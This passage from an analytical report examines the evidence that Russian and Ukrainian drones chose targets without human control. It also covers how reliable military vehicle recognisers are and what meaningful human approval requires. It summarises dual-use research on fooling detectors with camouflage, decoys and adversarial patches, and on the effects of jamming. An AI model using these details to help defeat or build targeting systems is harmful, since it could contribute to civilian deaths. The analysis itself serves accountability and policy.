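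STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu-2, advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning. Its chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say so after such a report, but the panel published nothing that contradicts him. The Libyan case shows that a weapon that might have been able to choose targets was present in a war, but it is poor evidence that the weapon chose any.

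### Russia's V2U

The evidence is much better for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg and an estimated range of 40 to 60 km. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published an examination of it in June 2025, four months after its first known use in combat. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone contains a camera, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, a drive that could store images of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots by the American company Nvidia. The HUR said that the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

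The drone also contained a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, so an operator could fly it by video over Ukraine's phone network.

CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. So nobody could have chosen a target for the later drones after launch. A missing modem is stronger evidence about targeting when the drone carries a warhead, because Russia also has a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute and can bring its pictures back without a link.

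CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. That is a reasonable judgement about what the later V2U can do, but it is harder to apply to a particular attack, because the best-known V2U attack took place while the drones still had modems.

Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, reported the attack in May 2025. By his account, seven V2Us flew to the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region, where they came across vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle and dived at them.

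If the account is right, a preset route does not easily explain what happened. But a Ukrainian SIM card would probably have worked in a Ukrainian-held village, so pilots could have seen the vehicles and decided to attack them. The modems do not prove that pilots were in control, because a modem would also be useful for sending back video to train the software. Beskrestnov thought that Russia was using the V2U's flights, which he put at 30 to 50 a day, for such training.

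Long War Journal offers two explanations for why the drones, if they did act alone, attacked civilian vehicles. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. The two explanations have very different legal consequences, and the wreckage of an exploded drone is unlikely to show which is correct.

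### Painted wings and swarming

Photographs show V2U wings painted in different colours. Beskrestnov inferred that the drones use the colours to recognise one another and keep formation, and CSIS accepts the markings as a sign of "swarm-like coordination". That purpose is a guess, because the colours could also help launch crews or observers tell the drones apart. The HUR's examination did not address swarming.

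Flying in a circle is also fairly simple, since a drone can do it by keeping the painted wing of the drone ahead in the same part of its camera picture. A swarm in the fuller sense divides up the work, and the Institute for the Study of War lists distributing and managing tasks among the things swarms need AI to do. A drone that skipped a truck another drone had just hit and attacked the next one would be good evidence of this. Beskrestnov's account of Velykyi Burluk contains nothing that specific.

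Swarming and target selection are separate abilities. Drones in a swarm could coordinate while attacking only what a person had marked, and a single drone can choose a target on its own.

### The MS001

The MS001 is a version of the Shahed, the Iranian drone on which Russia's Geran is based. In mid-2025 a Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described it as a weapon that sees, decides and strikes without outside commands. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media gave a more limited description of what appears to be the same type of drone, saying that machine vision on a Jetson Orin was "used for terminal targeting, essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead".

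A person can still choose the target of a self-guiding warhead, so the MS001 may be no more autonomous than the guided drones that both armies already use in large numbers. The presence of an Nvidia computer doesn't show whether a person chooses the target, because the computer can run software that follows a marked truck, software that looks for trucks, or software that only matches landscapes. In August 2026 the HUR found the same module in a Russian cruise missile.

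### Ukraine's own tests

The most explicit claim that drones have killed people without human approval concerns a Ukrainian trial. In a New Scientist article published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the trial had taken place about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, with what he called "Terminator mode" switched on. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that they cut their communications and searched for targets. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which describes the trial as a one-off, reports that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and that two Russian soldiers died.

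If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, these drones had no link, searched on their own and attacked what they found. But his account is the only evidence. He works in the industry that would sell such drones, and he gave the interview at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The government has not confirmed the trial, which would be hard to reconcile with its rule that people verify targets.

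No one watched the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that crews flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Chasiv Yar was under constant artillery and drone attack in 2024, so bodies and a burnt truck do not show which weapon was responsible. The crews may have had before-and-after pictures that showed the quadcopters were responsible, but Kokhanovskyy's account does not include any.

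The software's task in the trial was also simple. A drone programmed to hit anything in an area has to detect people and vehicles, but it doesn't have to identify which side they are on. The commander had in effect decided that everyone there was an enemy. The drones still selected the individual victims, which makes them autonomous weapons under the American definition.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, is a better-placed witness because he had access to the facts. He has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets themselves. The New York Times published his statement in August 2026, when the tests had caused no reported deaths, according to *NYT*, a summary of the newspaper's investigation by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. The statement is more credible because it does not help Ukraine's diplomats, but Fedorov is one of the keenest promoters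 of autonomy, and his public remarks have not always been consistent.

He had earlier announced the first combat use of a "mother drone" that carries smaller attack drones behind enemy lines. He said its AI "independently identifies and selects targets", according to The Kyiv Independent. Yet in a June 2026 interview, reported in dev.ua's *Fedorov*, he said "the next step" was cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them. He may have meant that an existing ability would spread to cheap weapons. He may also have used "selects" loosely in the earlier announcement, for software that finds an aircraft on an airfield that a planner has chosen. It would be unwise to treat either remark as a technical description.

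### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded beside the station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, whose ordinary version follows a target that an operator has marked. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators told the New York Times that the version used in this attack had no operator after launch.

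The experts gave several reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting a radio signal. Each recovered drone contained a Jetson Orin computer, and the experts could read its memory because it was not encrypted. They found images of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks.

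The investigators concluded from this that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. As it approached, the software was to look for propane tanks and choose one to hit. According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded there before the software could choose a tank.

Suspicion that these drones were autonomous predated the deaths. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and investigators had already found wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna. According to Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, Beskrestnov reported three days before the attack that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region. The report said that ordinary drone detectors might give no early warning of it.

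This case provides the strongest evidence so far that drones had no radio link and carried software to search for targets. The missing antenna and the radio silence both suggest there was no link. The list of target types in the drone's memory is stronger evidence of search software than a general-purpose computer would be. Some of the drones failed to explode, so the experts could examine nearly complete machines.

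All the technical findings come from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer in each, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own, but the photographs could not show what software was on them, and the newspaper relied on Ukrainian experts for what the code did. It would be surprising if the experts had invented a propane-tank recogniser. Another laboratory could check the claim, but none is known to have done so.

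The drone's behaviour adds little evidence that it could choose its own targets. A drone with stored images and the coordinates of a petrol station might hit a nearby building whether or not it was looking for tanks. This drone crashed before doing anything that a preset route would not explain.

It is also unclear how much the software had to choose, because a person had already picked the petrol station. A lawyer for the attacker could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. An opponent could reply that the operator may never have seen the tanks, and that the drone would have attacked whatever matched its training. It makes more sense to say that a person chose the place and the software was meant to choose an object within it. That is less autonomy than "fully autonomous" suggests,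 but much more than a drone needs to follow a truck that a pilot has marked.

The three victims died because a drone on its way to a civilian petrol station hit a building and nobody could steer it away, not because software mistook them for something else. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is probably right if it means that no person controlled or approved the final approach, but it would be wrong to conclude that a machine decided to kill these people.

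Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had caused civilian deaths. Four months earlier, her report had said that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements are compatible because casualties include the wounded, and a reported attack such as the one on Velykyi Burluk does not amount to a documented death caused by a drone known to have had no operator. Her later statement also does not contradict Kokhanovskyy's claim about Russian soldiers in 2024, since it covers only Russian drones and civilian victims.

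### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones during the day on 2 December, almost all of them at Kyiv. The Ukrainian air force said most appeared to be Geran-5s, which fly much like cruise missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Early counts of the dead ranged from eight to ten. OSNT.IN's *Attack on Kyiv, 2 December 2026* (2026) gives the latest count, nine killed and 59 injured. The drones or their debris damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy.

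Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to President Zelensky, said the drones were choosing targets with their onboard systems because jamming had left no alternative. Kyiv has one electronic warfare system that disrupts satellite navigation and another that disrupts radio control. With both working, he wrote, Russia was attacking the city "essentially 'anywhere'", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He added that jamming cannot bring a Shahed down or direct it to a particular area. If he is right, the jamming protected the intended targets, but the drones came down elsewhere in the city.

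His explanation is that the drones had lost their satellite positions and radio links, and that their software then looked for something to hit. These two claims need separate evidence. A lost drone can also come down wherever it happens to be, and the headline *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) fits that reading better. We would expect scattered damage from lost drones, drones that choose targets badly, and drones shot down over a city.

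Air defences caused some of the damage. Mayor Vitali Klitschko said that falling debris killed two people in one district. In another, a drone hit an infrastructure facility and killed three people, and Russia may well have intended that strike. The pattern of damage across the city is therefore weak evidence of how any one drone found its target.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also reports that the drones used autonomous guidance, citing research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the intelligence company Molfar. But "autonomous guidance" can mean navigating without satellites. She says only that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. She has written separately about a jamming-resistant navigation system for a version of the Geran-5, which could let a drone fly through Kyiv's jamming to an address that a planner had chosen.

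The drones over Kyiv flew by day, although attack drones do better at night. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think Russia did this to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. Daylight helps cameras find targets, but it helps equally when cameras are used for navigation. By 5 December nobody had published an examination of the wreckage comparable to the one from Zaporizhzhia, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that these drones selected their own targets.

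### Evidence that would settle it

Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a datalink may leave no operator logs or video, which makes the attacks hard to verify and easy to deny. Outsiders seldom see an attacker's records anyway. The wreckage can replace some of the missing evidence, because a drone that searches by itself has to carry descriptions of its targets. Russia could make much of this evidence unreadable by encrypting the drones' memory.

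The best proof would come from an unexploded drone examined by a laboratory outside Ukraine and Russia. The laboratory would check the drone for a control cable or any kind of receiver, and copy its memory before anyone altered it. It would then run the drone's software on video of the attack area. If the software picked out an unmarked vehicle and ordered the drone to dive, the test would prove that the drone could choose its own target. A flight log recording the same decision during a real attack would prove that it had done so.

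Without a log, investigators could look for evidence in where the drones hit. Suppose parked vehicles cover 5% of a village centre. If seven lost drones came down there at random, the chance that five or more would hit a vehicle is about six in a million. Such a result would rule out coincidence, but pilots could have steered the drones, or planners could have entered the vehicles' coordinates before launch. To exclude those explanations, investigators would need radio recordings that showed no control link and evidence that the vehicles arrived after launch.

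The drones' settings, the launch order and pictures of the area before and after the Ukrainian trial would be enough to test Kokhanovskyy's account of it. Ukraine presumably has these if the trial happened. In the Kyiv case, a few recovered drone computers would show whether the drones carried a list of things to attack or only a map.

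## How reliable are the AI components?

Software can find many of the vehicles in a drone's video, which helps an analyst who checks each alert. But no public evidence shows that the software can choose targets reliably where civilians live. It makes more mistakes when a scene differs from its training images or when the enemy disguises vehicles. Ukraine has published some performance figures, but not how often its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

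The hit rates that drone makers advertise mostly measure whether a drone reached a target that a pilot had already marked, so they don't show how reliable the AI components are.

### How a recogniser learns

Developers train an object recogniser on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it, for example as a tank. The recogniser is a neural network whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the network produces its own boxes and labels. A program measures how far these are from the human ones and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can label images it was not trained on.

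The software learns to recognize a tank from training images, not from a written definition, so it may rely on anything that set tanks apart in those images, including the mud around them. The human labels can also be wrong. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, checked five collections of drone images by hand and had to add missing bounding boxes and remove incorrect labels.

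Developers then test the recogniser on images they did not use to train it. A missed target is a military vehicle that the recogniser fails to flag, and a false alarm is an alert for something that is not a military vehicle. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

The software gives each box a confidence score, and its users decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more targets. A maker can therefore advertise a high detection rate by accepting many false alarms, so buyers also need to know the false alarm rate.

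### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In an area with 1,000 military vehicles and 50,000 civilian ones, it flags 900 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, so only about 47% of its alerts are correct.

Finding every military vehicle would raise the precision only to 50%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as does using the detector where there are few civilians:

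| Civilian vehicles per military vehicle | Precision if 2% of civilian vehicles trigger an alert | Precision if 0.2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 47% | 90% |
| 500 | 8% | 47% |

The same software is therefore much safer on a road that only an army uses than in a town. Wood and colleagues say that whether an army may use a system usually depends more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. The table gives a statistical reason for the ICRC's proposed limits on where autonomous weapons may operate.

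An analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a drone searching by itself could act on the same false alarm and attack a bus.

Harbour defences face a similar problem with drone boats disguised as ordinary craft. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested a check on how fast a boat approaches the place it might attack. In simulations, it caught 94–95% of boats that posed as pleasure craft and attacked head-on at 15 to 20 knots. But when combined with a second check, it raised false alarms on 12.3% of real recreational traffic. At that rate, a harbour with 200 pleasure craft passing in a day would have about 25 false alarms that day, and probably no attacks.

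### Ukraine's figures

Avengers is Ukraine's best-known image-recognition system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its developers have 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from Delta, the army's command system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. According to the ministry, Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment in the video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. It analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026).

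The 70% figure is hard to interpret. The ministry's statement refers to equipment, but InternetUA quotes the ministry as saying 70% of "all enemy targets", which would include soldiers on foot, who are much harder to spot. To calculate either figure, the ministry needs a list of everything that was there. If people made the list by watching the same video, it leaves out any vehicle hidden from both them and the software. An average also doesn't show how detection rates differ between, for example, a tank on an open road and a gun under a camouflage net.

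The missing 30% is not very worrying in itself, because analysts also watch the video, and a vehicle that one drone misses may appear in another's video.

The ministry also gives no results for false alarms, which is a more serious omission. If Avengers raised one per stream, analysts would have to reject more than 3,000 a day. The ministry gives no results for civilian vehicles either, and does not mention them among the objects in its training data. If developers did not label tractors and buses, the software may have had too few examples of what to ignore.

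These gaps matter less while analysts check the alerts. But the ministry now lets drone companies train their own software on the same frames, and some of that software may run on drones that have lost their link. A company would need to measure false alarms again for its own cameras and onboard computer.

### New places and small targets

A recogniser usually performs best on images like those it learned from. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in road layout, vehicle type, image resolution, lighting and camera angle among those that make aerial detectors perform worse.

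Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured the effect on thermal cameras. They trained a detector on nearly 25,000 thermal images from three collections, filmed mostly from 80 to 120 metres up. On other images from the same collections, it scored 63.3 out of 100 for mean average precision. This score rises when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately, so it is not the percentage of vehicles found.

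The researchers then tried two collections that the detector had not learned from. One had a similar viewpoint, and a drone had filmed the other from only 5 to 20 metres up. They also tested whether extra training images from the new settings would help:

| Test images | No training images from the new setting | With artificial thermal images | With real thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar viewpoint | 50.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
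| Much lower flight | 25.6 | 38.4 | 52.3 |

Software made the artificial images by converting ordinary colour photographs into thermal ones. Using them recovered part of the loss, which could help an army that has colour video of a new front but few thermal images. They can't replace real thermal images, because a colour photograph does not show whether a truck's engine is warm. The detector's task was also easier than choosing a target, since it only had to find vehicles, not tell tanks from cars.

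A test with real military vehicles gave worse results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 new frames from France and Norway. The team included researchers from TNO and the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. The frames showed people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100. On small objects filmed from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter measure that requires more accurate boxes around objects.

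Those scores understate the detectors' usefulness a little. Some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to a soldier. None had trained on military images, so software trained on Ukraine's frames should do much better. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data. But they merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell them apart.

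"Small" in this test meant an object covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. With the 640-pixel camera described earlier, a six-metre truck reaches 32 pixels in length only when the drone is within about 60 metres. At 25 metres a second, that leaves 2.4 seconds before impact. Better cameras allow earlier recognition, but a drone maker who saves money on the camera may lose the detail needed to tell an army truck from a delivery van.

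### Camouflage and decoys

Enemies also camouflage their vehicles, which can make them harder for AI to identify. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on similar pictures, but only 56.8 on 303 pictures of vehicles under branches, nets or special camouflage covers. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still clearly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart, because the camouflage covered the parts that distinguish them.

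When Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score rose to 69.9. Even laying plain black bars over the pictures raised it to 62.6, probably because the detector learned to recognize a vehicle from only part of it. Developers can therefore prepare for kinds of camouflage they know about, but an army that invents a new kind has an advantage until developers collect or generate pictures of it.

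Thermal cameras can see through some disguises, since paint and branches do not fully hide a warm engine. But special coatings can reduce or break up the heat pattern, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War reported that combat footage of Russia's Lancet showed it hitting artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets, though footage that an army chooses to publish is weak evidence of whether the weapon can find them.

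A decoy causes the opposite error, an attack on something worthless. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People had chosen those targets from drone video. An image-recognition system that relies mainly on shape could make the same mistake, and would probably repeat it with every copy until someone retrained it.

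### Images designed to mislead

Researchers can also calculate patterns that make a particular recogniser fail on a vehicle that a person would easily see in the same picture. These patterns work well when researchers paste them into digital images, but printed versions on real vehicles have given mixed results.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on or around cars to fool an AI detector, then filmed the cars from 40 to 60 metres up. The detector's confidence score for the cars fell to between about 20% and 75% of its normal level. However, the detector was old, and the researchers knew exactly how it worked, which an enemy usually would not.

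Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals in a physical test. The test was small, so the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% their simulation predicted. They also found that much of the apparent effect on detectors came from having an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

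For drone boats, Reifschneider found that hull patterns computed to mislead recognition software suppressed detection in up to 29% of attempts but never made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. An ordinary physical disguise could make a hostile boat look harmless, and could also get past a radar check. On this evidence, tarpaulins, wooden copies and false hulls are a greater concern for armies than computed patterns. That could change if an enemy captured the software and could test patterns on it, or tampered with its training data.

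### A correct label can still lead to an unlawful attack

Recognition software can identify a target correctly even when attacking it would be illegal. For example, it may accurately label a man as a soldier when he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Developers could train the software to detect raised hands, but a wounded soldier may not be able to raise them.

Ambulances are also hard to identify because they can look like troop carriers. The law protects military medical vehicles as well as civilian ones, and they lose that protection only if their users commit acts harmful to the enemy and, as a rule, ignore a warning. The MT-LB, a Soviet-designed tracked carrier that appears in the test by Liezenga and colleagues, can carry troops or evacuate the wounded, and both versions have the same shape from above. The red cross may be on the side, under mud, or missing because the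 crew fears it will attract attacks.

A recogniser can correctly identify a military vehicle that should not be attacked. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured some from the other, so a tank correctly identified as a T-72 may belong to the drone's own side. In 2022 Ukrainian farmers used tractors to tow away abandoned Russian vehicles. A drone that attacked one of these vehicles while it was being towed would have identified it correctly but might have killed the farmer.

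Some of this information comes from outside the image, such as reports of where friendly units are or which routes ambulances use. A connected drone can receive updates during the flight, but one without a link has only what its crew loaded before launch, which may become outdated if, for example, a vehicle changes hands.

### Failures in American trials

Components other than recognition can also fail. In August 2025 Reuters reported that, in US Navy trials off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

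DoD paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. The company said it stood by the safety and capability of its product.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed in a Navy test that May, and that sailors had warned of a possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such problems were typical of weapons development. The reply is fair up to a point, because trials are meant to find faults before weapons are used in combat. The same reasoning supports holding enough trials, with testers who do not work for the manufacturer.

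Software did not choose the wrong target in any of these accidents, or in the crash that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Laboratory recognition scores don't measure such failures, so tests have to cover the whole weapon.

### How armies test learned software

Testing normally begins with stored images and simulations, so developers can try thousands of scenes cheaply. Engineers then connect the real camera and computer to a simulated flight, and later fly the weapon on a test range. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions meant to resemble combat, with jamming and an opposing team that tries to fool it.

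Simulations help less with thermal cameras because realistic heat images are hard to generate, as Eker and colleagues note. On a test range, testers can use real heat and weather, but only a few vehicles and landscapes.

Exhaustive testing is not feasible. Ten types of vehicle, eight viewing angles, five distances, six kinds of weather, four seasons, five backgrounds and five kinds of camouflage make 240,000 combinations. At ten minutes a flight, one drone would have to fly continuously for about four and a half years to try each combination once. Even then, one successful flight per combination could miss a fault that appears one time in a hundred.

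Older software has many combinations too, but engineers can often read its rules and work out which cases matter. For example, they can work out which radar signals will trigger a Harpy. Nobody can read the millions of numbers inside a neural network this way, so engineers must rely much more on trials.

An AI system that does well in one trial may also do badly somewhere else. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors that search for small landmines from drones and ground robots. The detectors ranked differently in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones, and larger models were not consistently more robust. An army that chooses a detector based on one trial may therefore get the wrong one for its next war. Weapons that keep learning during use are even harder to evaluate, and Lundgren and Wood think they almost certainly could not go through the testing that armies require before fielding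 a weapon.

The United States has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks weapons independently of the services that buy them, from 94 people to about 46. He wrote in a memo that the office had redundant functions and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. In January 2026 his strategy for military AI listed testing and certification among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law.

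The military services and the makers still test weapons themselves after the cut, and removing duplicated paperwork may even speed up useful trials. But frequent software updates increase the testing needed, and the office now has half as many people to judge whether the services and makers tested properly.

### Are people any better?

Supporters of the humanitarian case for autonomy reply that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers under fire, who make terrible mistakes. About a quarter of the Americans killed in combat in the 1991 Gulf War died from friendly fire. On 29 August 2021, an American drone team in Kabul followed a white car for hours, mistook its driver for a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

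These cases show that people misidentify targets, but not how often. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many civilian vehicles crews saw and correctly left alone. Armies rarely record those decisions, and investigators hear mainly about decisions that went badly. Researchers can count every error in the public data on recognition software, but those data come from tests on stored images, not from combat. No published trial appears to have compared crews and software on the same combat video.

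Drones and human pilots could have the same error rate and still not be equally dangerous. Two tired pilots will often make different mistakes, and one may correct the other, while drones running the same software share its errors. But developers can correct a shared error in every drone with one update, while an army has to train each new pilot separately.

People also have information that a recogniser lacks. A pilot may know that an evacuation is under way or recognise a vehicle from the previous day. The comparison should therefore allow crews the radio reports and maps they normally use, because showing both the crew and the software only a single frame would favour the software.

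### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful trial would use combat video from places, seasons and cameras that were not in the software's training data. Independent testers would include footage of decoys, ambulances, surrendering soldiers and ordinary traffic, and establish from other sources what each object was. They would publish missed targets and false alarms separately for each type of object and each setting. Experienced crews would judge the same video under realistic time pressure.

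Suppose crews wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles and the software wrongly flags 1%. Testers would need to test each on about 2,300 civilian vehicles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine, with more than 100,000 video streams a month, could probably collect enough footage in a few weeks, although checking what each vehicle was would take much longer. Video alone can't test steering or how fear affects crews, so a separate trial on a range would have to put crews and complete drones under jamming and stress.

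If the software made fewer serious errors than the crews in every setting, that would supply the evidence the humanitarian argument now lacks. If it did better than the crews on open roads but worse in towns, armies would have good reason to allow autonomous attacks only on open roads. If a government refused to publish cases in which its software mistook civilian vehicles for targets, nobody else could tell which result applied to its weapons.

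## Does a human approval amount to control?

Armies that don't fully trust their software usually promise that a person will approve every attack. This protects civilians if that person can catch the software's mistakes, but if they have only two seconds and a blurred picture, their approval changes little except who gets blamed. Some military thinkers reply that the judgement that matters comes earlier, when a commander decides what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. That is true of some weapons, but probably fewer than they suggest.

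### Four conditions

Being formally "in the loop" is not enough, as Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, argue. The person must also be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, intervene and answer for the result. An inspector could check most of this by asking four questions:

- **Information:** Can the person tell, from the picture and reports at hand, whether the target is lawful and who is near it?
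- **Time:** Is there long enough to look at that information before the weapon strikes?
- **Authority:** Can the person refuse without being punished, and does anyone ever refuse?
- **A way to stop the attack:** Will the weapon obey a late order to abort?

A person who approves a system's action needs both accurate information and enough time to examine it, and better information does not make up for a lack of time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they could not control.

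Governments have a political reason to keep a person in the procedure even when that person can do little. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Support fell as the software took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

### A drone that loses its link after lock-on

The pilot in the earlier example locks a drone onto a truck from 500 metres away. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone flies the last 20 seconds alone.

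A cheap camera shows the truck as about four pixels at that distance, so the pilot can't tell an army truck from a delivery van. To have enough information, the pilot needs either a better camera or a reconnaissance drone that has identified the truck and kept it in view since. The time to decide depends on when the truck first appeared. If it appeared at 1 km, the pilot had 20 seconds before the drone reached the lock-on point.

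The pilot can refuse a strike by not locking on. But the drone may then be lost, and Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits, so the pilot has some incentive to lock on before checking the target.

Nobody can stop the attack after the link fails, but that alone doesn't rule out human control, because a gunner can't recall a shell either. A fairer requirement is that the pilot could foresee what might happen once they could no longer control the drone. If the drone flies for 20 seconds after lock-on, a bus travelling at 36 km/h can cover 200 metres in that time, so the pilot needs to know that the road is clear for at least that far in both directions from the truck. For a two-minute flight, the distance is 1.2 km, which few pilots could check.

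When the road is clear and the truck is well identified, the pilot has about as much control as a careful gunner and usually sees the target better. The pilot loses that control if the software can switch to another truck.

### Ten drones in one minute

Suppose that ten drones each find a possible target at the same moment. An operator needs 20 seconds to check each target, and the drones must attack within a minute or lose the chance. One operator can check only three targets in that time, so the army would need four operators to check all ten.

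What happens to the other seven targets depends on what the drones do when the operator doesn't answer. If they call off the attack, the army loses seven chances to strike, but the operator still controls every strike. If they attack unless someone objects, seven targets are attacked without being checked. If the operator instead hurries through all ten, each target gets six seconds. A government could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike whether the operator checked three targets properly or rushed through ten.

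Spreading out the attacks helps less than one might expect. If requests arrive at random and each check takes S seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check starts as ρS / [2(1 − ρ)], where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20-second checks, one request every 40 seconds keeps the operator busy half the time, and the average wait is 10 seconds. One request every 22 seconds keeps the operator busy about 90% of the time, and the average wait rises to about 90 seconds, long enough for a drone to fly more than 2 km. Prompt checks therefore require operators who are idle for much of their shift, which is hard to justify in an army short of people.

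Some attacks need fewer checks. One decision may be enough for ten drones sent against a column of tanks in open country, because the operator can identify the column as a group.

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The military has wide discretion to decide what is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the phrase as ambiguous, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision, like the 2012 original, did not explain it.

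Other requirements in the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. These rules cover the operator's information and, to some extent, the ability to stop an attack. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

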